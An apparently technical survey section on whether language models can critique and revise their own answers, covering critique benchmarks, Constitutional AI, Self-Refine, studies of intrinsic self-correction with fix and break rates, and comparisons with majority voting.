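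Models have clearly improved at judging code, although the tests differ. The best model tested in 2023 did barely better than chance, while the best in *FindTheFlaws* reached an F1 of 98%. In the same study, models still had room to improve in mathematics and science. Tasks that look easy can also be hard to criticise. Lin and colleagues found that models were worse at judging answers about counting objects than at producing them, but better at judging than producing answers in mathematics and code.

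Lan and colleagues provide broad but old evidence on open-ended writing. Models' critiques of translations, summaries and other language tasks averaged 4.9 out of 10, compared with 3.2 for mathematics and code. But when models rated other critiques, their ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.03 on the language tasks, against 0.23 on mathematics and code, so they could hardly tell which critiques of prose were good. Stronger models may be better at judging critiques, but higher scores for the critiques they write would not be enough to show this.

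*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) proposes a way to test models when no reliable answer key exists. One model writes a question and tries to criticise another's answer. The answer stands unless a judge upholds a critique that it is wrong or too obscure. If the question is faulty, or the judge can't settle the dispute with the effort available, the round doesn't count. This method rewards critiques that survive checking, but a wrong answer stands if the critic misses the error. Dropping unresolved disputes could also remove some of the cases that matter most for scalable oversight.

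### A model's own answers and other models' answers

Critics generally do better on other models' answers than on their own. Luo and colleagues found that large models were good at judging smaller models' answers, probably because those contained more obvious mistakes. Larger models were also better at judging their own mathematics. On questions about common misconceptions, however, models of every size judged their own answers about as well as chance. They suggested that the same false belief produces both the wrong answer and the wrong critique. Arithmetic mistakes are easier to notice on a second look.

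Lin and colleagues found that some weaker models judged a stronger model's answers about as well as the stronger model judged its own, or better.

Tang and colleagues had six models critique and correct their own answers to eight sets of mathematics and science questions. Five models became less accurate, by 1.8 to 5.1 percentage points on average. Only o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, improved, gaining 3.3 points. Its largest gain was on college mathematics, where its first answers had been unusually poor, but it lost more than 20 points on each of two science sets.

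The same models did much better on the easier sets when they criticised other models' solutions, half of which were wrong. They corrected 30% to 45% of all the solutions, out of a possible 50%, while for their own answers the figure was usually below 5%. This comparison exaggerates the difference because GPT-4o, for example, had already answered 94.9% of the grade-school problems correctly and had only about 5% left to correct.

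A model critiquing its own errors also faces questions it has just failed, while another model's errors may come from questions it finds easy. Luo and colleagues found that models judged answers less accurately on questions they were uncertain about, so question difficulty, rather than a particular weakness at spotting one's own mistakes, could explain some of the gap. A fairer test would give a critic its own wrong answers and other models' wrong answers to the same questions. Ebadian and colleagues left open whether current models judge their own proposed research designs as reliably as those of others.

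## From helping evaluators to revising answers

Saunders and colleagues collected critiques mainly for people to read, but they also gave the critiques back to the model that had written the summary and asked it for a better one. Over the next nine months, two other groups built methods around this second use. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful replies, then trained another model on the results. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a model improve its answer before returning it, without the training step.

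### Revision as a test of critiques

Saunders and colleagues used revision to check whether the critiques were good. If a critique contains useful information, a model given both the critique and the old summary should write a better summary than one given only the old summary. They therefore compared conditional refinement, which uses a critique, with direct refinement, which doesn't.

A single critique might be poor, so the model wrote several and used the one with the highest helpfulness score. For direct refinement, it wrote several new summaries, and the researchers kept the one it scored as least likely to be flawed. Some original summaries needed no changes, so the researchers also used the model's score to choose between the original and the revision.

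The researchers then measured how often the refined summary beat the original. Conditional refinement appeared to work better than direct refinement, but only with selected critiques, and selecting from more critiques seemed to help further. Both methods clearly improved the larger models' summaries but did little or nothing for the smaller models' summaries. Without the option of keeping the original, small models did especially badly at rewriting from a critique.

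Writing eight critiques takes more computation than writing one direct refinement, so part of the benefit might come from the extra computation. With roughly the same amount, the model could instead write eight summaries from scratch and keep the one it scored highest, which worked about as well as selecting critiques. Keeping the best of eight direct refinements seemed to work as well or better. The results were noisy, but they did not suggest that critiques were the best use of the computation. This fits the earlier finding that the model's scores were more useful than its critiques for picking good summaries.

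Fresh summaries did no better than revisions. This mildly surprised Saunders and colleagues, because a revision may have to start from a poor draft. They guessed that a model with a large enough budget should combine new answers with repeated revision, but left repeated revision for future work.

Two months before their paper, another group had tested revision with critiques written by people. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022), models had to follow feedback to remove certain words from a text, and only the largest, with 175 billion parameters, did so accurately. On summaries, revisions written with human feedback won 60.5% of comparisons with the originals, while those written without it won 50.3%, about what chance would produce. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) found a smaller difference, 63.9% with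 feedback against 59.4% without, with a margin of two points on each figure. Even a person's critique may add little when the model can already improve a summary without it.

### Critique and revision in Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests and explain why, and they wanted to train it without asking people to rate replies for harm. Instead, they wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution. The first stage of training works as follows:

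1. A model that RLHF has trained only to be helpful receives a prompt designed to draw out a harmful reply. In the paper's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app (which doesn't exist).
2. A written instruction based on one of the principles asks the model to identify ways in which its reply is harmful, unethical or illegal. The model answers that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
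3. A second instruction asks it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content. The new reply advises against hacking and mentions the invasion of privacy and the possible legal trouble.
4. The new reply takes the place of the old one, and the model repeats steps 2 and 3 with another principle drawn at random, until it has written four revisions.
5. The researchers train a fresh language model on the prompts and all the revised replies, mixed with ordinary helpful replies so that it remains useful.

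The model sometimes wrote a revision when it should have written a critique, or the reverse, so the researchers put examples of both in the prompt.

The critiques don't appear in the training data, so only the model that writes them needs to read them. Constitutional AI used 182,831 prompts with four revisions each, which makes more than 730,000 critiques, far more than people could have read at a reasonable cost. The second stage of the method doesn't need critiques. Instead, a model compares pairs of replies using the principles, and its choices replace human ratings of harm in reinforcement learning.

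Bai and colleagues scored the replies with reward models trained on human ratings. Scores for harmlessness rose with each revision, although the researchers warned that high scores were less reliable. Scores for helpfulness fell. When the researchers read the replies, they found that the first revision usually removed most of the harm and that later ones improved them less obviously. The model trained on the revisions was less harmful than the one that had written them, but more harmful than a model trained on human ratings of both helpfulness and harm. It became less harmful than that model only after the second stage.

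The researchers also skipped the critique and asked directly for a revision. Small models produced less harmful revisions when they wrote a critique first. For large models, the critique made no noticeable difference, though revisions that followed one were always very slightly better. Saunders and colleagues had found nearly the opposite, since their small models could not make use of critiques. The difference between the tasks may explain this. A summary improves only if the model finds what is missing or wrong, whereas a critique of a harmful reply can help just by reminding a weak model to refuse.

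The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the original replies. In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and the model gives practical tips. After the first critique, it advises against theft and suggests food banks. The second critique calls this reply perfect, but the procedure requires a revision anyway. The fourth critique is that mentioning illegality may be too intense for young children, although the user never mentioned children. The fourth revision then drops the statement that stealing is illegal.

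A contractor could have rejected that last critique, but the model acted on it. The damage was small because the model was also instructed to remove harmful content, which set the direction of the revision whether or not the critique was correct. With a mathematics problem, the model has no such direction to follow, so a false critique could do more harm.

Bai and colleagues kept the critiques even though large models could revise almost as well without them. They thought critiques might make the model's reasoning more transparent and help it uncover subtler harms.

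### The Self-Refine loop

Self-Refine uses one model, M, to write the answer, criticise it and revise it. Given a task x, the model writes a first draft, y₀. In round t, it writes feedback fₜ on the current draft and then a new draft:

fₜ ~ M(feedback prompt, x, yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ ~ M(revision prompt, x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)

The sign ~ means that the model generates the text on the left given the text in brackets. The revision prompt includes all earlier drafts and feedback, so the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The loop does not change the model's weights, and it stops when the feedback lists no further changes, when a score passes a set threshold, or after a fixed number of rounds, at most four in the experiments.

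In one of the paper's examples, x asks for code that adds up the numbers from 1 to N. The draft y₀ goes through them one at a time:

`for i in range(n+1): res += i`

The feedback f₀ is that this is slow because it uses brute force, and that the formula n(n+1)/2 would be better. The new draft y₁ uses the formula:

`return (n*(n+1))//2`

For n = 4, both programs return 10. For n = 1,000,000, the first performs about a million additions, while the second performs one addition, one multiplication and one division.

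This feedback identifies a flaw and explains how to fix it, so the model has mostly worked out the revision before it starts revising. Madaan and colleagues wanted this kind of feedback, which they call actionable, so they wrote example feedback and revisions for the prompts to show the model, with up to eight examples per task.

Later drafts are not always better. Asked to invent an acronym for a long title, the model produced USTACCSF, TACC-SIM, TACCSF and TACC-SIMF in turn, and scored them 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25. The method can return the highest-scoring draft, in which case the model also chooses the final answer.

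### Results on seven tasks

The first version of the paper, from March 2023, mostly tested GPT-3.5 and a related OpenAI model for code:

| Task | Measure | Model alone | With Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | Human preference | 15.3% | 84.7% |
| Replying in a conversation | Human preference | 27.2% | 37.6% |
| Inventing an acronym | Human preference | 11.8% | 23.5% |
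| Writing a text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts | Coverage | 4.0% | 22.5% |
| Making code more readable | Readable variable names | 37.4% | 51.3% |
| Making code faster | Programs optimised | 9.7% | 15.6% |
| School mathematics | Problems solved | 71.3% | 76.2% |

A later version added ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Madaan and colleagues reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points across tasks. GPT-4's preference score for conversation rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. On mathematics, GPT-4 improved only from 92.9% to 93.1%, about three more problems out of 1,319.

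The conversation scores add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of the same comparisons. Judges preferred the refined reply about three times in four, where two equally good methods would each have scored 50%. The mathematics scores are separate success rates, so the average gain of 20 points combines two different kinds of measurement. The researchers did the human judging themselves, without knowing which method had produced each output.

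GPT-4 had little room to improve on mathematics, but a test with ChatGPT suggests that the gain was also small because Self-Refine fixes visible errors of form more readily than errors in reasoning. When the prompts contained instructions but no examples, Self-Refine raised the share of problems solved from 22.1% to 59.0%. ChatGPT had to write programs that computed the answers, and 71% of its first programs lacked a return statement, which the instructions had clearly required. Much of the gain came from adding that statement. When the first program was already valid, Self-Refine did not improve the results, so the test gave no sign that ChatGPT could correct its own reasoning.

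Self-Refine also needed a fairly capable model. Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model, could write first drafts but often failed to produce feedback in the required format. Even when the researchers supplied the feedback, the model often repeated its draft or made up a conversation. This agrees with the earlier evidence that small models can't use critiques well, whatever their source.

Saunders and colleagues had found that writing several answers could work as well as revising one. Madaan and colleagues tested this by having ChatGPT write four answers without feedback, and judges preferred the refined answer to all four. However, a full run of four rounds takes nine calls to the model (one for the draft and two for each round), so the two methods may not have used the same amount of computation. The comparison also measured preference rather than correctness. Later researchers re-examined Self-Refine's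 gains with stricter comparisons.

### How much the feedback mattered

To see whether the content of the feedback mattered, Madaan and colleagues replaced it with a general request, such as to improve the efficiency of the code, or removed it altogether:

| Task | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing sentiment | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |

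On code, the difference between specific and generic feedback was small, about 15 programs out of 1,000. On sentiment, the score is the gain in human preference over the original draft, so 0 means that revising without feedback brought no improvement.

Feedback seems to have mattered much more in Self-Refine than in Constitutional AI, where large models revised almost as well without critiques. But the revision instruction in Constitutional AI named the kinds of content to remove, whereas the model in Self-Refine's no-feedback test had no clear instruction about what to change. It usually repeated the same output or made unrelated changes. Some of the value of feedback in Self-Refine may therefore come from restating the goal, which a better revision prompt could also do, rather than from diagnosing a fault in the draft.

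In slides for their conference talk, Madaan and colleagues suggested that the loop works because earlier drafts show the model what not to write. That can't be the whole explanation, because the sentiment test failed when the model saw its earlier drafts without feedback.

The researchers also read 35 cases in which Self-Refine had improved an answer and 35 in which it had not, all from mathematics and code optimisation. Bad feedback caused 94% of the failures. It put the error in the wrong place in 33% of all the failures and suggested an unsuitable fix in 61%. In the remaining 6%, or about two cases, the feedback was good but the model carried it out badly. In 33% of the successful cases, the model improved the answer even though the feedback was partly wrong.

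These figures suggest that capable models were worse at writing good feedback than at following it. They don't show that the models were good at deciding which feedback to follow, because when a model made a bad change that the feedback called for, the researchers attributed the failure to the feedback. In assisted evaluation, by contrast, a person who accepts a false critique has also made a mistake.

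### What Self-Refine owes to oversight research

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that improve models through feedback in words, describes Self-Refine as "building on" Constitutional AI. The Self-Refine and Constitutional AI papers suggest a looser connection.

Self-Refine cites both oversight papers, but mainly to distinguish itself from them. It lists the work of Saunders and colleagues among methods that train a model to refine text, and its first version lists Constitutional AI among methods based on reinforcement learning. That version also cites both papers for the claim that feedback from a prompted model "has yet to be found to be beneficial". This is a reasonable reading of Bai and colleagues' result for large models, but it is less fair to Saunders and colleagues, whose critic was specially trained and whose selected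 critiques did help. The only finding Self-Refine clearly takes from the two papers is that models learn to use feedback well only once they are large enough.

For the idea of drafting and revising, Madaan and colleagues cite research on how people solve problems and write, including Linda Flower and John Hayes's 1981 theory of the writing process. They also discuss an editing model that learned from changes to Wikipedia articles and a system that repaired programs using error messages from a compiler, the software that translates code for a computer to run. Reflexion, another method from 2023, had a model reflect in writing on its failed attempts. Several members of the Self-Refine team had already worked on improving model outputs with written feedback before either oversight paper appeared.

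The oversight researchers had drawn on some of the same work. Saunders and colleagues credited earlier studies in which human feedback improved programs, image recognition and summaries, and work that used language models to repair security holes. Bai and colleagues called the methods of Saunders and colleagues and of Scheurer and colleagues "very similar" to their own first stage. All three papers cite the 2022 study of human feedback on summaries, so it is the clearest common source. Its aim of making models behave as people prefer was also close to that of oversight research.

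Madaan and colleagues overstated how new it was for a model to criticise and revise its own output. The conference version of their paper describes Self-Refine as the only method in which a model writes feedback on its own output and then uses it to refine that output. But Saunders and colleagues had already used one model to write summaries, critiques and revisions, and Bai and colleagues had used one model to write a reply and then criticise and revise it four times. Neither paper offered a general method for improving everyday answers. Self-Refine did, using only prompts, on tasks from generating acronyms to speeding up programs. It also treated the revised answer as the final product, whereas the earlier papers used revisions to test critiques or as training data.

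The purpose of the critique also changed. Saunders and colleagues wanted critiques that a person could check. Bai and colleagues still aimed for oversight, but they had people write principles for the model instead of judging its replies for harm. They said they wanted to make human supervision more efficient, not remove it. They also warned that reducing the need for human feedback would make it easier to deploy systems that people had not thoroughly tested and observed.

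Madaan and colleagues aimed for better outputs without costly training data or human feedback. They tested whether answers improved, but not whether the feedback would help a person judge an answer or whether the model had left out flaws it could detect. A method can improve answers without passing either of those tests, so its success is weak evidence about oversight. Without a human reader, the loop also has no independent check on errors that the model makes both when it writes and when it criticises, a problem Tayal and colleagues call circularity.

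## Self-correction without outside information

When a model drafts, criticises and revises an answer by itself, it gains no new information. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) called this process intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer without feedback from people, tools, other models or an answer key. They also asked why a model that could correct its answer wouldn't give the right one at once.

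One possible reason is that checking an answer can be easier than producing it, as the complexity argument for critiques assumes. Another is bad luck. Models usually choose each word partly at random, so one unlucky choice can spoil a solution that the model would normally get right. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, express this as a formula. Suppose the answer a model is heading for is correct with probability λ, but with probability h a slip replaces it with one of the other k − 1 options. The chance of a correct answer is then

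λ(1 − h) + (1 − λ)h/(k − 1).

With four options, λ = 0.7 and h = 0.1, accuracy is 64%, so a second look that removed every slip would raise it to 70%. But slips are no reason to prefer revising to starting again, because if the model is heading for the same answer each time, most fresh attempts will reach it and a vote among them will also remove the slips.

Huang and colleagues doubted that a model's reasoning improves at all when it reviews its own answer. In their view, a well-trained model with a good prompt already gives its best answer the first time. Asking it to look for problems adds no information about the question and may lead it to change a correct answer.

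### Fix rates and break rates

Whether revision helps depends on how often it repairs wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. Let a be the share of answers that are right before revision. The fix rate f is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the break rate b is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Accuracy after revision is

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f,

so the change in accuracy is (1 − a)f − ab. Revision helps only if (1 − a)f is greater than ab, or equivalently if f/b is greater than a/(1 − a).

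If a model is right 95.5% of the time, 955 of every 1,000 answers are right and 45 are wrong. If revision spoils 2% of the right answers, it loses about 19 of them and has to correct 42% of the wrong ones to make up for the loss. At this accuracy, the share of wrong answers it corrects must be about 21 times the share of right answers it spoils (0.955/0.045) to break even. Even perfect revision would raise accuracy by only 4.5 points.

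*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) similarly separated keeping right answers from correcting wrong ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, applied this distinction to 29 open models, and two results show why starting accuracy matters. Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics and Llama-3.1-70B on yes-or-no reading questions both corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller model changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, yet its accuracy rose from 17.4% to 43.0%. The larger model did so with only 5.4%, but because it started at 89.3%, its accuracy fell by about one point. The smaller model's first score is suspiciously low for this test. Zhang found that length limits and answer formats affected some scores, so part of that model's gain may come from a second chance to answer in the required format.

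*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends the calculation to many rounds by treating both rates as constant. Accuracy stops changing when fixes and breaks balance, at a = f/(f + b). With the rates above, further rounds would raise the smaller model's accuracy towards 65% and lower the larger one's towards 87%.

A model could break fewer correct answers by revising only the answers that need it. Zhang trained a small classifier to decide this from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. On the reading questions, revising everything lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. But the classifier can block useful revisions. On questions about cause and effect, one model scored 56.1% with the classifier, compared with 83.7% when every answer was revised. Zhang calls these results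 exploratory because the records don't always show that the classifier's training and test questions were separate.

### Three controls

Several studies had reported that models could correct their own reasoning. Huang and colleagues repeated some of these experiments, each time removing an advantage given to the revised answers. The models they tested are now several generations old, but the controls apply to any claim of self-correction.

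The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again with the review available. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised with oracle labels | Revised without them (one round) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% |
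| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% |

Earlier experiments had used oracle labels, the known correct answers, to stop revising as soon as the model was right. Because correct answers were never revised, the break rate was zero and accuracy couldn't fall. This method also rewards guessing, since the model gets another try only when it is wrong. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, and the model had up to two more tries after a wrong answer. If GPT-3.5 had picked untried options at random, its score would have risen from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the 89.7% it reached.

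Without the labels, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, and all four scores fell. On GSM8K, GPT-4 lost a net eight problems in a sample of 200. Only nine of its original answers were wrong, so it must have changed between 8 and 17 of its 191 right answers to wrong ones. This is a small sample, but GPT-3.5 answered the full test sets, and on CommonSenseQA it must have changed about half of its right answers or more to wrong ones.

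The wording of the request explains some of the loss in accuracy. In one example, GPT-3.5 was asked how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. It correctly answered $75, but switched to a wrong figure when asked to "find problems with your answer". The wrong options in CommonSenseQA often seem somewhat relevant, which makes switching easy. Huang and colleagues therefore tried more neutral requests, such as asking the model to verify whether its answer was correct. These reduced the losses, but none raised accuracy above its initial level. On GSM8K, GPT-4-Turbo scored between 88.0% and 91.0% after one round, compared with 91.5% at first, and Llama 2 scored between 43.5% and 58.0%, compared with 62.0%.

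The second control was for the amount of computation. Revising an answer takes several responses, and a model could instead use those responses to answer the question repeatedly and take the most common answer. Huang and colleagues compared this majority vote with a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticised each other's solutions to GSM8K problems. The debate scored 83.2% and the vote 85.3% with six responses each, and 83.0% and 88.2% with nine. They concluded that debate had improved on a single answer because it combined several attempts, not because the copies corrected each other.

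The third control was for the wording of the first prompt. For Self-Refine's task of writing a text from given concepts, a later version of the paper reported that coverage of the concepts rose from 44.0% to 67.0%. But the first prompt hadn't clearly said that the text must include all the concepts, and this requirement became clear only in the feedback step. When Huang and colleagues put it in the first prompt, the first draft covered 81.8% of the concepts, and Self-Refine's loop then lowered coverage to 75.1%.

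In 2024, Ryo Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the wider literature and found similar problems. Reported gains often depended on reliable outside feedback that would not be available in practice, or on unfair comparisons.

### Finding an error and correcting it

A model may fail to correct an answer because it can't find the error or because it can't fix it. Gladys Tyen and colleagues tested these abilities separately in 2024 and reported that models were poor at finding reasoning errors but could correct them when given their location. This suggests that self-correction fails mainly at the critique step, which is consistent with Madaan and colleagues' finding that bad feedback caused most of Self-Refine's failures.

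*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that telling a DeepSeek model which step was wrong raised the number of solutions it corrected from 5 to 8 out of 30, but the same kind of hint lowered GPT-3.5's number from 45 to 26 out of 168. GPT-3.5 had recognised 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong, compared with 57% for the DeepSeek model, so its main problem was not failing to notice errors. However, the test included only wrong solutions, so GPT-3.5's high figure could partly reflect a tendency to call any solution wrong.

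More recent models also benefit greatly from being told what to fix. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in subjects including law, mathematics and the humanities. GPT-4.1 marked each answer against a checklist of about ten items, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. Over five turns without help, Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate rose from 29.5% to 31.3% and GPT-5's from 27.5% to 29.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% when given the checklist after its first answer, and 94.7% when told which items it had missed.

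These jumps probably overstate how much the models were held back by failing to find errors. The checklist showed them what the marker wanted, and some of its items may not have been obvious from the question. Lee and colleagues did not report how well the models would have done with the checklist from the start, a comparison that Huang and colleagues' third control requires. In another test, models received half of the items they had missed. They fixed those well but made much less progress on the rest.

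Some errors go uncorrected even though the model could recognise them elsewhere. Earlier comparisons between a model's own errors and other models' errors had often used different questions. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, used the same error twice. In the simplest case, the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 appeared either in the user's message or as the beginning of the model's own reply. The blind spot is

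1 − (accuracy after the error in its own reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in users' messages but only 28% of those in its own replies, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average over 14 models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, which suggests that the models often could have corrected the error but did not. Tsui attributes this to training data, since ordinary examples of good answers rarely show someone noticing and correcting a mistake.

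But planted errors make the hidden ability look larger than it is. When Tsui showed models errors they had made naturally and left uncorrected, as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The result for "Wait" also comes from answers that already contained an error, so it doesn't show how often adding the word to a right answer would make it wrong.

### Newer models

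Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and reported how often revision fixed wrong answers and broke right ones. Their results give the following fix and break rates. SAT contains logic puzzles like 3-SAT, BBEH contains hard reasoning tasks, and HLE contains expert-level questions.

| Model and test | Accuracy before and after | Fix rate | Break rate |
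|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% → 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% → 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE multiple choice | 11.0% → 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT | 97.0% → 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% → 85.1% | 25% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH open answers | 80.9% → 82.3% | 9% | 0.5% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 gained slightly on HLE, but the gain could be chance and isn't evidence that the model recognised its errors. It lost more than three quarters of its right answers and came out ahead only because it had so few to begin with. Gemini 3 Pro seems to have been more selective. It started from a much higher accuracy and still gained a little because it rarely changed a right answer. Its gain was statistically significant on the open answers but not on multiple choice. The general claim that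 models can't correct their reasoning without help is therefore out of date, but the strongest model tested gained only a little on reasoning. Stav and colleagues did not test whether fresh attempts would have done as well.

In Zhang's wider sample, the effect of revision varied with the model and the task. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on cause and effect. In a separate test on the reading questions, 11 models revised the same first answers under five instructions. Average accuracy fell under all five, and it fell least when the instruction was neutral. Under instructions that pushed harder for a change, the models replaced more correct answers with wrong ones than the reverse.

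Reasoning models, which write out long solutions before they answer, may gain less from a separate revision step. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found only marginal gains from adding one to DeepSeek-V3, and suggests that the model already corrected itself while producing its first answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) looked for such corrections in eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They marked each point where a model reached a possible answer and checked whether the reasoning that followed changed it. More than 90% of these follow-up passages only confirmed the answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points between the first possible answer and the final one, while the extra reasoning made up 17% to 48% of the text. The models also re-examined their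 answers more often on easy problems than on hard ones.

A model's written reasoning doesn't always show where it corrected an error. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted errors into the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models as they solved school mathematics problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, the final answer was right even though the error was still in the reasoning. The models wrote out a correction less than 6% of the time. This kind of self-correction improves answers without producing a critique that a person could check.

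### Refining or resampling

Even when revision improves an answer, the same computation might do more good if the model used it for fresh attempts. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, compared the two at equal cost, counting every token that a method generated, including its critiques. Self-Refine ran for three rounds on 150 questions from each of two mathematics tests, using small Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters:

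| Model and test | One answer | Self-Refine | Majority vote at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

In five of the six cases, Self-Refine got the same number of problems right as a single answer, while using about five or six times as many tokens. The vote did better every time, and three of the differences were still significant after Mirzaei corrected for testing several methods at once. Across the study's 36 comparisons, which also covered other methods such as debate, no method reliably beat the vote, and in ten comparisons the method did reliably worse.

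Mirzaei also tested whether models could judge their own attempts. A model wrote eight solutions and picked the best, and Mirzaei compared its choice with the most common answer among the eight. The smallest model's choices were 8.0 and 11.3 points less accurate on the two tests. For the largest model, the differences were 2.0 and 1.3 points and could have been due to chance. Reflexion retries only when the model judges its answer wrong, and the smallest model never retried because it approved every answer it gave.

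Bilal and colleagues reached a more favourable result by combining the two approaches. A model writes eight solutions, takes each through four rounds of rewriting, critique and correction, and then votes among the results. On the MATH-500 test, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0% with this procedure, compared with 29.4% with an ordinary vote among eight solutions. A specialised mathematics model with 7 billion parameters improved from 79.0% to 81.6%. However, the full procedure makes 104 calls to the model (8 for the first solutions and 96 for the revisions), while the ordinary vote makes 8. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that this is not an equal-budget comparison. The small model reached 55.6% without the critiques, so most of its gain came from rewriting.

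*The Sequential Edge* (2025) is better evidence for refinement because it gave both methods the same number of tokens. On difficult science questions, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 6.6 to 8.9 points higher when it repeatedly refined one solution than when it voted among separate ones. The advantage held for budgets from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens per question. This model is larger and newer than Mirzaei's, and the questions are harder. On hard questions, the most common answer is more likely to be wrong, and a vote would then select it. Splitting a budget among several attempts also leaves fewer tokens for each. The balance between refining and resampling may therefore differ for stronger models, but results from one model on one test aren't enough to establish this.

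Voting also requires answers that a program can count. It works for a number or a multiple-choice option, but not for an essay or a mathematical proof, where every attempt is worded differently. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) applies repeated checking and revision to olympiad problems, which ask for proofs. For tasks like these, the alternative to refinement is to write several answers and have a model pick one, but then the model again has the problem of judging its own work.

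### Why style and explicit constraints respond better

The easiest flaws for a model to correct are those it can find by comparing its answer with the request. In a SAT problem, a clause such as "x or not y" is satisfied if x is true or y is false. The model can check each clause separately, and if all of them hold, it has no reason to change its answer. This may explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro changed none of their right answers to wrong ones on SAT. The first prompt also contained the clauses, so the gains on SAT did not come from requirements introduced only at revision. Within BBEH, Stav and colleagues also found that revision helped more on tasks whose answers two other models rated as easier to check.

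A mathematical solution is harder to check because each step depends on earlier ones. The model has to redo the reasoning and may repeat its mistake. Explicit rules do not always prevent this. In a 2023 test of planning with fully stated rules, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and a colleague had GPT-4 write plans and criticise them. To check a plan, GPT-4 had to keep track of how each action changed the situation. It approved many plans that did not work, and this loop of writing and criticism did much worse than one with a reliable outside checker.

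Style is easier to judge than reasoning because the evidence is in the text. Huang and colleagues accepted that models can recognise an inappropriate reply even if they can't find an error in their reasoning. The request also specifies the direction of the revision, as in Constitutional AI. Since many texts would be acceptable, a rewrite is less likely to turn a good answer into a wrong one.

Fluent revisions can hide a lack of progress on content. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes a study of literary translation by nine models. Revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent gains in how well the translation conveyed the original meaning. It moved the text towards the model's preferred style instead of correcting the draft's errors.

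A model with no clear standard to check its answer against may revise it only because it was asked to. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved, but only two did so significantly.

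Chen and colleagues report that papers on intrinsic self-correction had become rare by 2026. Almost all the new systems they surveyed that revised their own output drew their critiques from something outside the model, such as the result of running a program or evidence found by searching.

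## Revision guided by tests, tools or a second model

A model can revise better with outside information, which may come from running a program against tests, from tools such as search engines, or from a different model. A passed test gives the model a reason to leave a right answer alone, which lowers the break rate. An error message can show where a wrong answer fails, which raises the fix rate. A good test settles whether the answer is right, while a search engine supplies evidence that the model still has to interpret, and a second model supplies only its judgment, which may be wrong.

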